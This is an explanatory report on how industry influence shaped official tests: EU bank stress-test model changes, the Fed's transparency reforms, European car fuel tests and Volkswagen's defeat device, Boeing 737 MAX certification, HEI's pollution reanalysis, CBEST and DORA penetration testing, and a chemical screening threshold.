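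Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, investigated whether European banks changed their models to suit the scenario. They used the projected loss rates that the EBA publishes by bank, country and type of loan to estimate how each bank's model linked losses to economic growth, unemployment and inflation, first for the 2014 test and then for the 2016 test. They could then apply the 2014 models to the 2016 test's recession scenario and loans. For example, if a bank's 2014 model gave losses of 13 and the bank projected 10 in the 2016 test, the change of model had lowered projected losses by 3.

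*How EU banks modelled their stress away* (2018) reports that total projected losses in 2016 would have been about 28% higher if banks had not changed their models. For the ten banks that gained most, the reduction in projected losses averaged 15% of their core capital. Banks that stood to lose most from the new scenario tended to make the model changes that reduced their projected losses most. The reductions were also greater for larger portfolios, where a change has more effect on the total.

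Some of that pattern could be a statistical artifact, because the old model's projected losses in the new recession enter both sides of the comparison with opposite signs. If Niepmann and Stebunovs overestimated a bank's sensitivity in 2014, the bank would appear both to face a harsher scenario and to have softened its model. Banks might also have been honestly improving their models, but this explanation fits poorly because the models' overall accuracy stayed about the same, and the banks that made the biggest changes had started with some of the better models.

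When the EBA published the results, share prices rose more at banks whose model changes had cut their losses most, and so did the cost of insuring those banks' debt against default. If investors had believed the loans were safer, that cost should have fallen. Instead, they seem to have expected lower capital requirements and larger payouts to shareholders.

Supervisors had some effect on the banks' models. Models tended to improve at banks with little spare capital, which supervisors had more reason to watch, but tended to get worse at stronger banks. Gyntelberg, Passaro and colleagues (2022) reported that the EU was planning a "hybrid" test that would combine banks' and supervisors' models.

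Niepmann and Stebunovs, who worked at the Federal Reserve, suggest that the Fed's approach probably leaves banks much less room for manipulation. That seems right, but a regulator may also have motives to skew the results. The two cite research by Bird and colleagues, who found that the Fed appeared to bias results in favour of large banks and against poorly capitalised ones.

### Should the authority publish its model?

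American banks had long complained that they couldn't see how the Fed reached its results. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*, several business groups sued in 2024, arguing that the secrecy broke the law on how agencies make rules. In October 2025 the Fed invited comments on its models and scenarios (Federal Reserve, 2025). It adopted changes on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. The Fed will now seek comments every year and average each bank's results over two years, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026).

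The argument for publishing the models is that outsiders cannot show that a secret model is wrong. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, complained of limited transparency, large swings from year to year and the lack of "any meaningful appeals process", according to ABA Banking Journal. A modelling error that raises a bank's capital requirement costs the bank money, and may cost its borrowers money too. Publication would also let universities repeat the calculations and find errors that benefit the banks.

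Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the proposals, thinks banks will game a published model. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicted "overly optimistic projections" and weaker capital requirements. A bank can game the Fed's model by changing which loans it makes. If the model projects a 4% loss on each of two kinds of property loan, but the bank knows one of them would lose 8%, it can make more of the riskier loans, charge a higher interest rate and hold no extra capital. Behn and colleagues expected banks to adapt to official models in this way.

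Keeping the model secret is only a partial defence, though, because a bank could learn a good deal about it from the previous year's result. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite a study by Glasserman and Tangirala, which found that banks' projected losses in the Fed's 2013 test were almost perfectly correlated with those in the 2014 test.

Barr also objects that consultation slows the test down. He dissented again in February 2026, in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026), when the Fed kept banks' stress buffers at their existing levels instead of updating them with that year's results. An update might have lowered some requirements, because banks' total capital fell by less in the June test than in any other since the Fed reformed the system in 2020 (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). But the same delay after a bad year would leave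 banks with too little capital.

The Fed expects the final changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to 鲍's Chinese news report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Averaging begins in 2028, so that it uses only models that have been open to public comment. Whether the overall level holds will depend on the comments and how the Fed responds to them. Banks have the most money at stake and the staff to study the models, and their trade associations have already sent detailed recommendations, as SIFMA's *Fed Proposal Marks Progress in Improving Stress Test Transparency* describes. The Fed will still run the test, but banks will have a regular chance to influence its design. A published count of the model changes that raised projected losses and those that lowered them, with the comments behind each change, would show how banks use that chance.

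## Why did tests written with carmakers and aircraft makers miss real dangers?

The method itself was at fault in the European fuel test and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, whereas most of the error in banks' capital requirements came from the estimates that banks put into the formula. The fuel test assumed that drivers accelerate gently, and the certification assumed that pilots respond to a failure within about four seconds. Manufacturers designed their products around these assumptions and the authorities used the same assumptions to check the products, so a pass was no evidence that the assumptions were true.

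### A very gentle drive

Until 2017, new car models in the EU got their official fuel and pollution figures from the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a fixed pattern of speeds that a driver followed on rollers in a laboratory. The test took 20 minutes, according to Auto Express' *Real world and official fuel economy gap grows*, and covered 11 kilometres at an average of 34 km/h. In one stretch the driver took 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h. Gardner Business Media's *Gap Grows Between European Test and Real-World Fuel Economy* lists other unrealistic conditions, including a "cold start" at 85°F (29°C) and test weights below normal.

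The city part of the cycle dates from around 1970, when officials wanted to compare the exhaust of different cars under identical conditions. A slow, repeatable drive was enough for that. The test became a problem when governments used it to tax cars and, from 2009, to set binding targets for carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, which rise in proportion to the fuel a car burns.

The rollers have to resist the car as air and tarmac would, and the carmaker supplied that setting, called the road load. On a test track, engineers bring the car up to speed, put it in neutral and time how long it takes to slow down. The resistance is the car's mass times its deceleration. If a 1,400 kg car takes 8 seconds to slow from 85 to 75 km/h, a loss of 2.78 metres per second, the resistance is 1,400 × 2.78 / 8, or 486 newtons. Hard-pumped tyres, a very smooth track and a warm, still day might stretch the time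 to 9 seconds, which lowers the measured resistance to 432 newtons. The rollers would then resist the car 11% less at that speed in every later laboratory test.

The rules allowed much of this. They set ranges for things like tyres, temperature and the slope of the track, and a carmaker could choose the favourable end of each. It could also charge the battery fully before the test, so the engine had less work to do, and declare a CO2 value about 4% below the laboratory's measurement.

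The procedure is part of the UN's vehicle regulations, which a working party of governments maintains in Geneva. Only governments vote, but the carmakers' international association attends, submits proposals and joins the small groups that prepare the technical text. In Brussels, carmakers also sat in the European Commission's expert groups, and national officials voted on the EU's version. Regulators and carmakers therefore developed the test together, though it is hard to trace any single tolerance to a carmaker's request. Most tolerances have an ordinary engineering reason, because drivers can't follow a pattern of speeds exactly and the weather changes from day to day. Like the smoke alarm manufacturers' requests, the tolerances were individually defensible but together made the test easier.

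The authorities also delegated much of the testing to technical services, which the carmakers hired and which often worked in the carmakers' own laboratories.

### Savings on paper

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, compared the official figures with fuel records from ordinary driving. It found that new cars emitted about 9% more CO2 than their official value in 2001 and 42% more in 2015 (ICCT, 2016). Its researchers Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) give lower figures of 4% for 2001 and 37% for 2016 in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, but the gap grows by 33 percentage points in both sets of figures.

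Cars' average official emissions fell from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre between 2001 and 2017, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy 'gap' stabilising*. If actual emissions were 9% higher than the official value in 2001 and about 40% higher in 2017, they fell from 185 to 167 grams, a cut of 10% instead of 30%. This fits the initiative's statement that the gap between official and actual values cancelled two-thirds of the improvement on paper.

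The gap between laboratory and road results more than doubled between 2009 and 2015, after the EU had attached targets to the laboratory result. If the test were merely unrealistic, the gap should have stayed fairly steady. ICCT (2017) compared more than 1.5 million cars in four markets and found that the gap grew fastest in the EU between 2001 and 2014, with smaller increases in Japan and the United States. Technology may explain part of the growth, because an engine that switches off at red lights saves more fuel in a test with many long stops than on a motorway. But carmakers also had growing reason to use every tolerance the test allowed, and the officials who approved their cars looked only at laboratory results.

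### What the road tests found at Volkswagen

Volkswagen cheated on a different measurement, emissions of nitrogen oxides, which are gases that damage the lungs. In 2013 the ICCT hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on American roads with portable analysers connected to the exhaust. The ICCT expected the cars to do well, because American limits were stricter than European ones, and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. One car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both met it in the laboratory.

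The engineers published these results in 2014 without knowing the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars, but California's air regulator tested them again and found they still emitted too much. California and the EPA then threatened to withhold approval from the company's next diesels. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software detected the official test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

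Such software is called a defeat device, and both American and European law prohibit it. Volkswagen broke the rules by using one, whereas testing with hard tyres was allowed, however poor the rules were. Some other practices are harder to classify. EU law lets carmakers reduce exhaust cleaning when this is necessary to protect the engine, and they relied on that exception to reduce it in cool weather. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Volkswagen cars whose exhaust cleaning worked fully only between 15 and 33°C had a defeat device, and that the exception can't cover one that would operate for most of the year.

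### How much worse may a car be on the road?

Officials and carmakers were already working on a road test for pollutants when the scandal broke. Weeks later, in October 2015, national officials voted on the *conformity factor*, the multiple of the laboratory limit that a car could emit on the road. They set it at 2.1 from 2017 and 1.5 from 2020, both looser than the Commission had proposed. For diesels, the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides was 80 milligrams per kilometre, so the first factor allowed 168 milligrams and the second would allow 120.

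Portable analysers are less precise than laboratory ones, which justifies some margin. The factor of 2.1 was much larger than the imprecision justified, and it was also meant to give carmakers time to redesign their engines. The European Parliament came close to vetoing it.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 the EU's General Court agreed that the Commission had no power to loosen a limit that legislators had set. In 2022 the Court of Justice overturned this ruling because the cities had no standing to sue, which left open whether the factors were lawful. By then the dispute mattered less, because the same EU committees that began with a generous margin had cut the factor to 1.43 as they got better measurements of the analysers' accuracy. They have since cut it to 1.1, or 88 milligrams, for the newest approvals.

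### A better cycle, and a meter in every car

The road test sets no limit for CO2. To measure CO2, the EU replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later. A UN group that included carmakers wrote this method too, but its cycle is longer and faster, and its rules for setting the road load are tighter. The ICCT expected it to halve the gap, but Peter Mock of the ICCT warned that its "new loopholes" could let the gap grow again, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017).

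| Cars registered in | Type of car | Source of road data | CO2 above the WLTP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Combustion and hybrid | German drivers' website | 8% |
| 2022 | Combustion and hybrid | German drivers' website | 14% |
| 2021 | Combustion and hybrid | Meters in the cars | 18% |
| 2023 | Combustion and hybrid | Meters in the cars | 19% |
| 2021 | Plug-in hybrid | Meters in the cars | 265% |
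| 2023 | Plug-in hybrid | Meters in the cars | 401% |

When ICCT (2024) reported a 14% gap, the European carmakers' association ACEA objected that drivers' records were "not fully representative", according to Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. It said the only official source was the fuel meter that EU law has required in new cars since 2021. The objection was reasonable, but the meters show a larger gap than the drivers' records did. The European Commission's first report covered 988,231 vehicles, and Autocar's *Report finds WLTP hugely over-estimates car fuel economy* gives the gaps as 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesels. The Commission cautioned that these early data were not broad enough for firm conclusions. The table's meter figures come from Díaz and colleagues' later analysis of about 8 million cars.

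The official figures for plug-in hybrids are so inaccurate because they depend on an assumption about how often owners charge their cars. In a hypothetical example, a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the method assumes that owners drive 85% of the distance on electricity, the official value is 15% of 150, or 22.5 grams. If they actually drive 30% on electricity, the car emits 105 grams, nearly five times as much. Even a perfect laboratory measurement of the engine would not correct this error, because it comes from the assumption about the owner.

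The EU corrected the assumed electric share in 2025 and has scheduled another correction for 2027, but a draft in the European Parliament would suspend the later corrections, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026).

The WLTP is clearly a better method than the NEDC, but it still overstates progress. Díaz and colleagues estimate that between 2018 and 2023 new cars' average emissions fell by 28% in official figures and 15% on the road. Excluding zero-emission cars, they fell by 16% in official figures and 1% on the road.

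The meters make it possible to act on this every year. The latest data cover 9.9 million vehicles, according to the European Environment Agency. By 31 December 2026, the Commission must propose a way to use such data to adjust each carmaker's CO2 figure from 2030 onwards, and judge whether the adjustment is feasible, as the agency's *Real world emissions for cars and vans* explains. If the EU adopts the adjustment, carmakers will gain less from cars that do well only in the laboratory.

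### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated aircraft certification work for decades, and in 2005 it created a programme that gave manufacturers more authority to do this work on its behalf. Boeing pays the employees, known as authorised representatives, who check its designs against FAA requirements.

The method they apply is also partly a joint product. The FAA writes the regulations and guidance, often with advice from industry committees. For each new aircraft, the manufacturer then negotiates with the FAA over which versions of the rules apply and how it will show that the aircraft meets them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes the whole certification process as the result of this negotiation. The FAA set up the review panel, with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign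 aviation authorities, after two 737 MAXs crashed. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors for this angle. On both flights that crashed, that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

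### Four seconds

A manufacturer must rate how dangerous each possible failure is, and a worse rating brings stricter design requirements. For normal flight, Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, the rating relied on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would easily recognise the problem, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the procedure they had memorised. These assumptions were consistent with the FAA's regulations and guidance.

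Boeing checked MCAS's hazard rating in a flight simulator, where engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. They didn't simulate the failed sensor. In the real aircraft, that failure also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The simulator pilots therefore didn't have to diagnose several problems at once, as the pilots on the accident flights did. No crew responded as Boeing had assumed, either on those flights or on an earlier Lion Air flight that landed safely.

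Under FAA guidance, "immediately" often meant within four seconds, with one second to notice a failure and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so four seconds of movement came to a little over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. On the Lion Air flight, the first automatic movement lasted 10 seconds.

The guidance told test pilots how long to wait before responding to a failure that they knew was coming. Manufacturers seem to have treated it as a prediction of how quickly a surprised airline pilot would respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked for studies behind the guidance and found none. It traced the three-second figure back to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A manufacturer had to justify its figure for noticing a failure only if it assumed less than one second.

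The panel found a similar problem in a probability calculation. One kind of MCAS failure could have a probability of no more than one in 10 million. Boeing's assessment multiplied the chance of the failure by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions, so the system itself only had to meet a limit of one in 10,000. The panel believed the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing which conditions to test in flight, not for this kind of calculation.

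### What Boeing knew and the FAA did not

Boeing had some evidence that pilots might not respond within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the committee's Democratic staff, found no evidence that any of the four authorised representatives who knew of this told the FAA. Boeing had no legal duty to report it. In 2015 and 2016, authorised representatives raised concerns within Boeing that MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly. Those two problems came first in the FAA's later list of faults to fix in the aircraft (FAA, 2021).

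The representatives' position made it hard for them to be independent. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a draft 2020 survey, 56% of employees in the FAA's own certification service thought that outside influence on the agency was excessive and affected safety.

The House staff call this regulatory capture. Their best evidence of intent is a record of a 2013 Boeing meeting, which contains a warning that if the company emphasised MCAS as a new function, there might be "a greater certification and training impact". That meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard, because it shows the company trying to avoid closer scrutiny. But the four-second assumption was decades older than the MAX, and none of these investigations found that Boeing had lobbied for it. The flaw in the method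 can be explained without capture, although Boeing's silence made it harder to find.

### In defence of the regulators

Boeing and the FAA both said they had followed practices that had produced safe aircraft for years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). The safety record largely supports them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the world's rate at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and US airlines had lost one passenger in more than a decade. Most aviation authorities delegate, and the panel thought that even extensive delegation needn't compromise safety if the authority stays involved. But the average crash rate can be low despite a bad assumption if earlier designs seldom depended on that assumption as heavily as MCAS did.

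The other defence is that regulators have too few staff to do all the testing themselves. No regulator could check every part of an airliner, and European authorities could hardly have run every test on every version of every car. But overseeing manufacturers' work also takes expert staff. The panel found that the FAA office supervising Boeing may have had too few specialists on the MAX, and that some of its engineers had little experience of key technical aspects of the aircraft. Separate groups also received information about MCAS in fragments, so nobody at the FAA saw the whole system.

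Joint work with industry had produced warnings. In 2001 an advisory group of regulators and manufacturers recommended updating the main rule on system safety assessments, but the FAA had not done so when it certified the MAX in 2017. It adopted a new rule in 2024. The NTSB notes that a joint FAA-industry study in 2002 concluded that methods for predicting how people respond to failures needed improvement. The firms therefore aren't solely to blame for the old method, because the FAA was slow to adopt corrections that some of them had helped write.

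### The 2020 law and delegation since

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and the assumptions behind them. The FAA may not delegate the review of a safety assessment until it has reviewed and validated any assumptions about human behaviour. It must also approve the people a company chooses to act on the FAA's behalf, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties.

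An expert panel created by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit and made interference less likely. But a company can follow every rule against pressure and still control its employees' careers, and the panel saw remaining opportunities for retaliation, for instance in decisions about pay.

Boeing employees still act for the FAA in 2026, because the agency renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years from June 2025. In September 2025 the FAA also began to let Boeing issue the final certificates for some newly built 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again, alternating weekly with the agency's inspectors. The FAA had taken that job back in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. These certificates cover whether Boeing built each aircraft correctly, so an aircraft can pass even if its design rests on a bad assumption.

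### Why repeating the tests would not have helped

Repeating a test can catch a false result, but it would have revealed little here because the tests' authors and assessors shared a false assumption. A second laboratory that put the same car through the NEDC with the carmaker's road-load setting would have got roughly the official figure. It would probably also have passed a Volkswagen with a defeat device. A second engineer who accepted the FAA's guidance on pilots would have had little reason to question Boeing's rating. Evidence from outside the agreed procedure exposed the false assumption: drivers' fuel records, an exhaust analyser on the road and, for the MAX, the flight recorders of two crashed aircraft.

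Some of that evidence existed early. In 2011 the Commission's own research centre reported that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the limits allowed. In 2013, four years before the FAA certified the MAX, a study by NASA researchers and colleagues found that airline pilots took substantially longer to recognise and respond to abnormal events than the FAA's guidance assumed, even when the pilots expected the events. Outside measurements are of little use if the authority can ignore them and keep using its own method.

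The EU and the United States now both require the authority to make a further check, but with different kinds of evidence. The EU's meters record how much fuel millions of drivers actually use. The American law requires the FAA to validate assumptions about pilots. How much that achieves depends on whether FAA staff measure pilots' reactions or only read the manufacturer's reasoning. In 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to develop tested methods for validating these assumptions, with input from industry and from experts on human behaviour.

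## Have any jointly funded or jointly run schemes kept their independence?

Industry funding doesn't always lead to results that favour industry. After industry questioned two studies that supported stricter air pollution limits, the Health Effects Institute, an American research body that carmakers help to fund, confirmed the studies' findings. British banks hire testers to break into their systems, and regulators can read the testers' reports. Opinion is more divided on a chemical screening rule that scientists with industry ties helped to write.

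### One sponsor on each side

The head of the EPA and the chief executives of motor companies discussed the idea for the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in 1978 and 1979, and it opened in 1980. In its slides, HEI gives the motive as finding "a better way to produce science we can trust". The EPA normally pays half of the core budget, and makers of vehicles and engines pay the other half. Because evidence about whether exhaust fumes do harm affects the case for regulation, a study slanted either way would usually anger one of the sponsors.

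The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors agree on who joins HEI's board, but neither has representatives on it. The board appoints two scientific committees without consulting the sponsors. The Research Committee chooses studies by competition, and the Review Committee, which has no part in choosing them, examines the results. HEI publishes every result with the Review Committee's commentary.

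The sponsors have some influence over which questions HEI studies. HEI's *Conflict of Interest Policies* bars sponsors' employees from both committees, but lets sponsors comment on draft calls for research proposals. HEI may also use sponsors' employees on visits to laboratories, or as outside reviewers of its special reports. A carmaker could use these channels to argue against studying an awkward question, but not to suppress a finding. Publishing all results doesn't prevent this, because it covers only studies that were commissioned.

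### Redoing the Six Cities study

In 1993 Harvard researchers reported on 8,111 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. Death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, and the researchers linked the difference to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across. In 1995 a second team used American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults and reported a 17% difference in death rates between the most and least polluted cities.

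The EPA relied on both studies when it set new limits for fine particles in 1997. Industry and members of Congress wanted other analysts to have access to the original data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis instead, and the American Cancer Society joined in.

According to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), the institute's board appointed nine experts to oversee the project and excluded anyone who had worked on the original studies. Two critics of the studies joined the panel. Suresh Moolgavkar had suggested that the Harvard team might not have allowed properly for smoking, and Sverre Vedal had argued that a few years of pollution readings couldn't support firm conclusions about long-term exposure. Thirteen teams applied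 to do the work, and the panel chose one led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, after checking for close ties to the original researchers and for advocacy on either side of the EPA's limits. The original researchers supplied data and answered questions but took no part in the analysis, and the institute printed their comments in the same volume.

Auditors first checked a sample of the original records. They found a few mistakes in how the researchers had coded or included participants, but none materially changed the results. They couldn't audit the air pollution data behind the Cancer Society study, so Krewski's team assembled its own data from historical records and got essentially the same answer. The team also repeated the original calculations.

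| Study | Gap in fine particles between the most and least polluted city | Extra deaths, original | Extra deaths, reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 18.6 micrograms per cubic metre | 26% | 28% |
| American Cancer Society | 24.5 micrograms per cubic metre | 17% | 18% |

The original researchers had evidently done their calculations correctly, but the two studies don't agree especially well. If risk rises steadily with pollution, the reanalysed figures imply about 14% more deaths for every 10 micrograms in the Harvard study and about 7% in the other. Recalculation could not show which figure was closer to the truth.

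Krewski's team reproduced the published results and then changed the assumptions behind them. When it added facts about the participants that the published analyses had left out, such as physical activity, lung function and marital status, the link between particles and deaths barely changed. It also added facts about the cities, such as incomes and water hardness, and most of these made little difference.

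Some changes to the analysis did weaken the link between pollution and deaths. Pollution had fallen during the Harvard study, and when the team allowed for this, the link weakened substantially but remained statistically significant. Allowing for the fact that neighbouring cities tend to have similar pollution and death rates also weakened it. So did including sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil that was itself linked to deaths. The team concluded that the deaths may be due to "more than one component" of polluted city air. HEI's reviewers agreed, and added that no single study of this kind can establish a cause.

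The reanalysis therefore produced findings that each main sponsor might have found unwelcome. It confirmed research that industry had doubted, and raised the possibility that some of the harm the EPA attributed to fine particles came from another pollutant. This is good evidence of independence, although carmakers had less at stake than the coal-burning power companies, which weren't among HEI's core sponsors.

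### What the reanalysis left open

Outsiders can't freely repeat the work. The data agreement barred HEI and Krewski's team from knowingly passing the original records to anyone without the original researchers' written consent, so everyone else had to trust the team that HEI had chosen. That was a fair way to protect the participants, but in August 2013 the House science committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data from the same two studies.

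The reanalysis did not persuade the most determined opponents. Reilly (2025), in *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence*, quotes Steve Milloy, a former coal lobbyist, who calls the EPA's claims about fine particles "all lies". Industry can also use a careful reanalysis to delay a rule. This one took about three years, but the EPA had already set its limits, and HEI timed the results for the agency's next review. If the EPA had waited for the reanalysis before setting limits, industry would have gained those three years whatever the team found.

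The greater danger now is to the funding of the Health Effects Institute (HEI). *HEI Annual Report 2025* shows that EPA grants for its main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry's contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The EPA's share of this combined funding fell from 45% to 30%. The EPA also paid $5.1 million for separate research on energy, more than double the previous year's amount, so it remained the larger funder overall. But HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received, and its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million in two years.

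In September 2025 the EPA began to break up its Office of Research and Development, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development* (2026). The Health Effects Institute (HEI) lists that office first among its EPA supporters in *HEI Sponsors*. The Trump administration had also proposed cutting the EPA's budget by 55%. Congress's spending bill for 2026 rejected the deepest cuts, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Funding Salvaged in US Congress Spending Bill*, but the agency's overall budget doesn't guarantee HEI's grant.

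Even a full grant might not restore the old balance between HEI's sponsors. HEI's design works best when one sponsor wants to find harm and the other would rather not. Reilly reports that the administration wants to roll back important clean air rules, so the EPA's leaders may now have much the same preferences as the companies. If so, equal funding would be a weak safeguard for HEI's independence.

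### Breaking into banks by appointment

Since 2014, British regulators have used CBEST to test how well banks, insurers and other important financial firms withstand a cyberattack. According to ITPro's *Bank of England unveils cyber security framework*, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority oversaw its creation with help from CREST, a non-profit body whose members sell security testing. The regulators control the method, so banks have less influence over it than they had over Veritas, but the banks help to plan and run each test.

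The regulator first names the services it wants tested, such as payments. A small control group inside the bank proposes a list of the computer systems that support them, and the two sides agree on what the attackers will try to do, such as steal data or shut down a system. One outside company then studies who might attack the bank and writes the scenarios, and another carries them out on the bank's working systems. The exercise usually takes 9 to 12 months, including about 14 weeks for the attack.

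Almost nobody at the bank knows about the test, so it measures how security staff react to what they believe are real criminals. If the secret gets out, the control group must tell the regulator immediately.

The bank hires both companies, which gives them a reason to be lenient. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* requires the bank to choose accredited providers. Accreditation depends on checks by the Bank of England and CREST, including examinations for the people in charge. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* also includes standard contract clauses that let the regulator demand every draft as well as the final report. If a bank persuaded its testers to soften a finding, the regulator could discover the change by comparing the versions.

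The testers must also tell the regulator if they suspect the bank of manipulating the result. The guide's examples are leaving vulnerable systems out of the scope, warning the security team, altering the final report, and pressing the testers for a positive outcome. A testing company that hopes for more work from the bank may still be tempted to keep quiet. The bank must also report testers who manipulate the process.

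The bank keeps some control for good reasons. It can halt the attack if it fears damage to a live system, and it removes technical details such as system names before the regulator sees a report, because a leaked copy would help real attackers. The guide forbids unnecessary redaction, but the bank decides first what is necessary.

### Thirteen tests, 469 successful tactics

Banks do badly in parts of these tests. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, published in January 2026, covers 13 assessments in which testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. A tactic is one step in an attack, such as stealing a password, rather than a complete break-in. Many of the weaknesses were basic, including unpatched computers, passwords kept in ordinary spreadsheets, and some help desks that barely checked who was calling. Poorly tuned alarms also made some firms slow to notice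 an attack in its early stages.

The same assessments included a questionnaire about how well each firm collects and uses intelligence on potential attackers. On average, firms scored themselves above the target in every area. A supervisor who had only the questionnaire would have had a much more favourable picture than the attackers' results gave, though the two don't conflict, since a firm can be well informed about criminals and still have weak passwords.

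After the test, the bank writes a plan to fix the problems, and supervisors check its progress. Until 2023 only the participating firms received the results, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). A public annual summary now describes the weaknesses, but it doesn't name firms or give the number of tests in which the attackers reached their main goal. So customers can't compare banks, and researchers can't check whether tested banks later suffer fewer serious incidents than similar untested ones. The regulators could make that second comparison themselves and publish the totals without identifying any bank.

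Secrecy may also help explain why the tests are so frank. A bank whose defences fail has to pay for repairs and answer to its supervisor, but the failure isn't reported in the press and doesn't automatically raise the bank's capital requirement, so the bank has less reason to dispute a bad result.

### The European version becomes law

The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018, and national authorities could decide whether to adopt it. As in Britain, the bank being tested hires outside specialists and the authority oversees the test, but no single EU body accredits the testers. Instead, the framework sets requirements that a bank must apply when choosing them.

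Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has made such tests compulsory for the financial firms that authorities select. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) gives the detailed rules, including how authorities choose the firms and what each phase of a test involves. According to DORA TLPT's *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, a selected firm must normally be tested at least every three years, with at least 12 weeks of active attack. The attackers report within four weeks of finishing. They then work through the attack with the firm's defenders, who write their own report.

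DORA is looser than CBEST in letting some firms use their own employees as attackers. A&O Shearman's *EU Delegated Regulation on threat-led penetration testing published in OJ* (2025) explains that the rules are meant to ensure these employees are independent and competent. But like Boeing's authorised representatives, they depend on the firm for their pay and careers. The law limits this risk by requiring outside testers for at least every third test, and for every test at the large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly.

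At the end of the test, the authority gives the firm an attestation that authorities in other EU countries can accept. It certifies that the firm carried out the test properly, so a bank can receive one even if its defences failed in the first week. DORA doesn't require anyone to publish the findings.

### A chemical rule with industry authors

The threshold of toxicological concern is a rule for deciding when a chemical needs no toxicity tests of its own. Food contains traces of many untested substances, some from packaging, and testing them all on animals would be impossible. The rule sets a daily intake below which harm is unlikely, based on the chemical's structure and what is known about other chemicals.

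The toxicologist Ian Munro and colleagues published the main thresholds in 1996, using animal tests of 613 chemicals that they sorted into three classes by structure. Within each class, they ranked the chemicals by the highest daily dose that had no observed effect, then took the 5th percentile. For the class expected to be most toxic, this was 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Dividing by the usual safety factor of 100 gives 1.5 micrograms per kilogram, or 90 micrograms a day for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. An untested chemical in this class passes if people take in 20 micrograms a day, but needs more data if they take in 200.

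About one in 20 of the chemicals in Munro's set would have had stricter limits if judged by their own test results. That error rate is an explicit part of the rule, but it holds for a new chemical only if it resembles those in the set.

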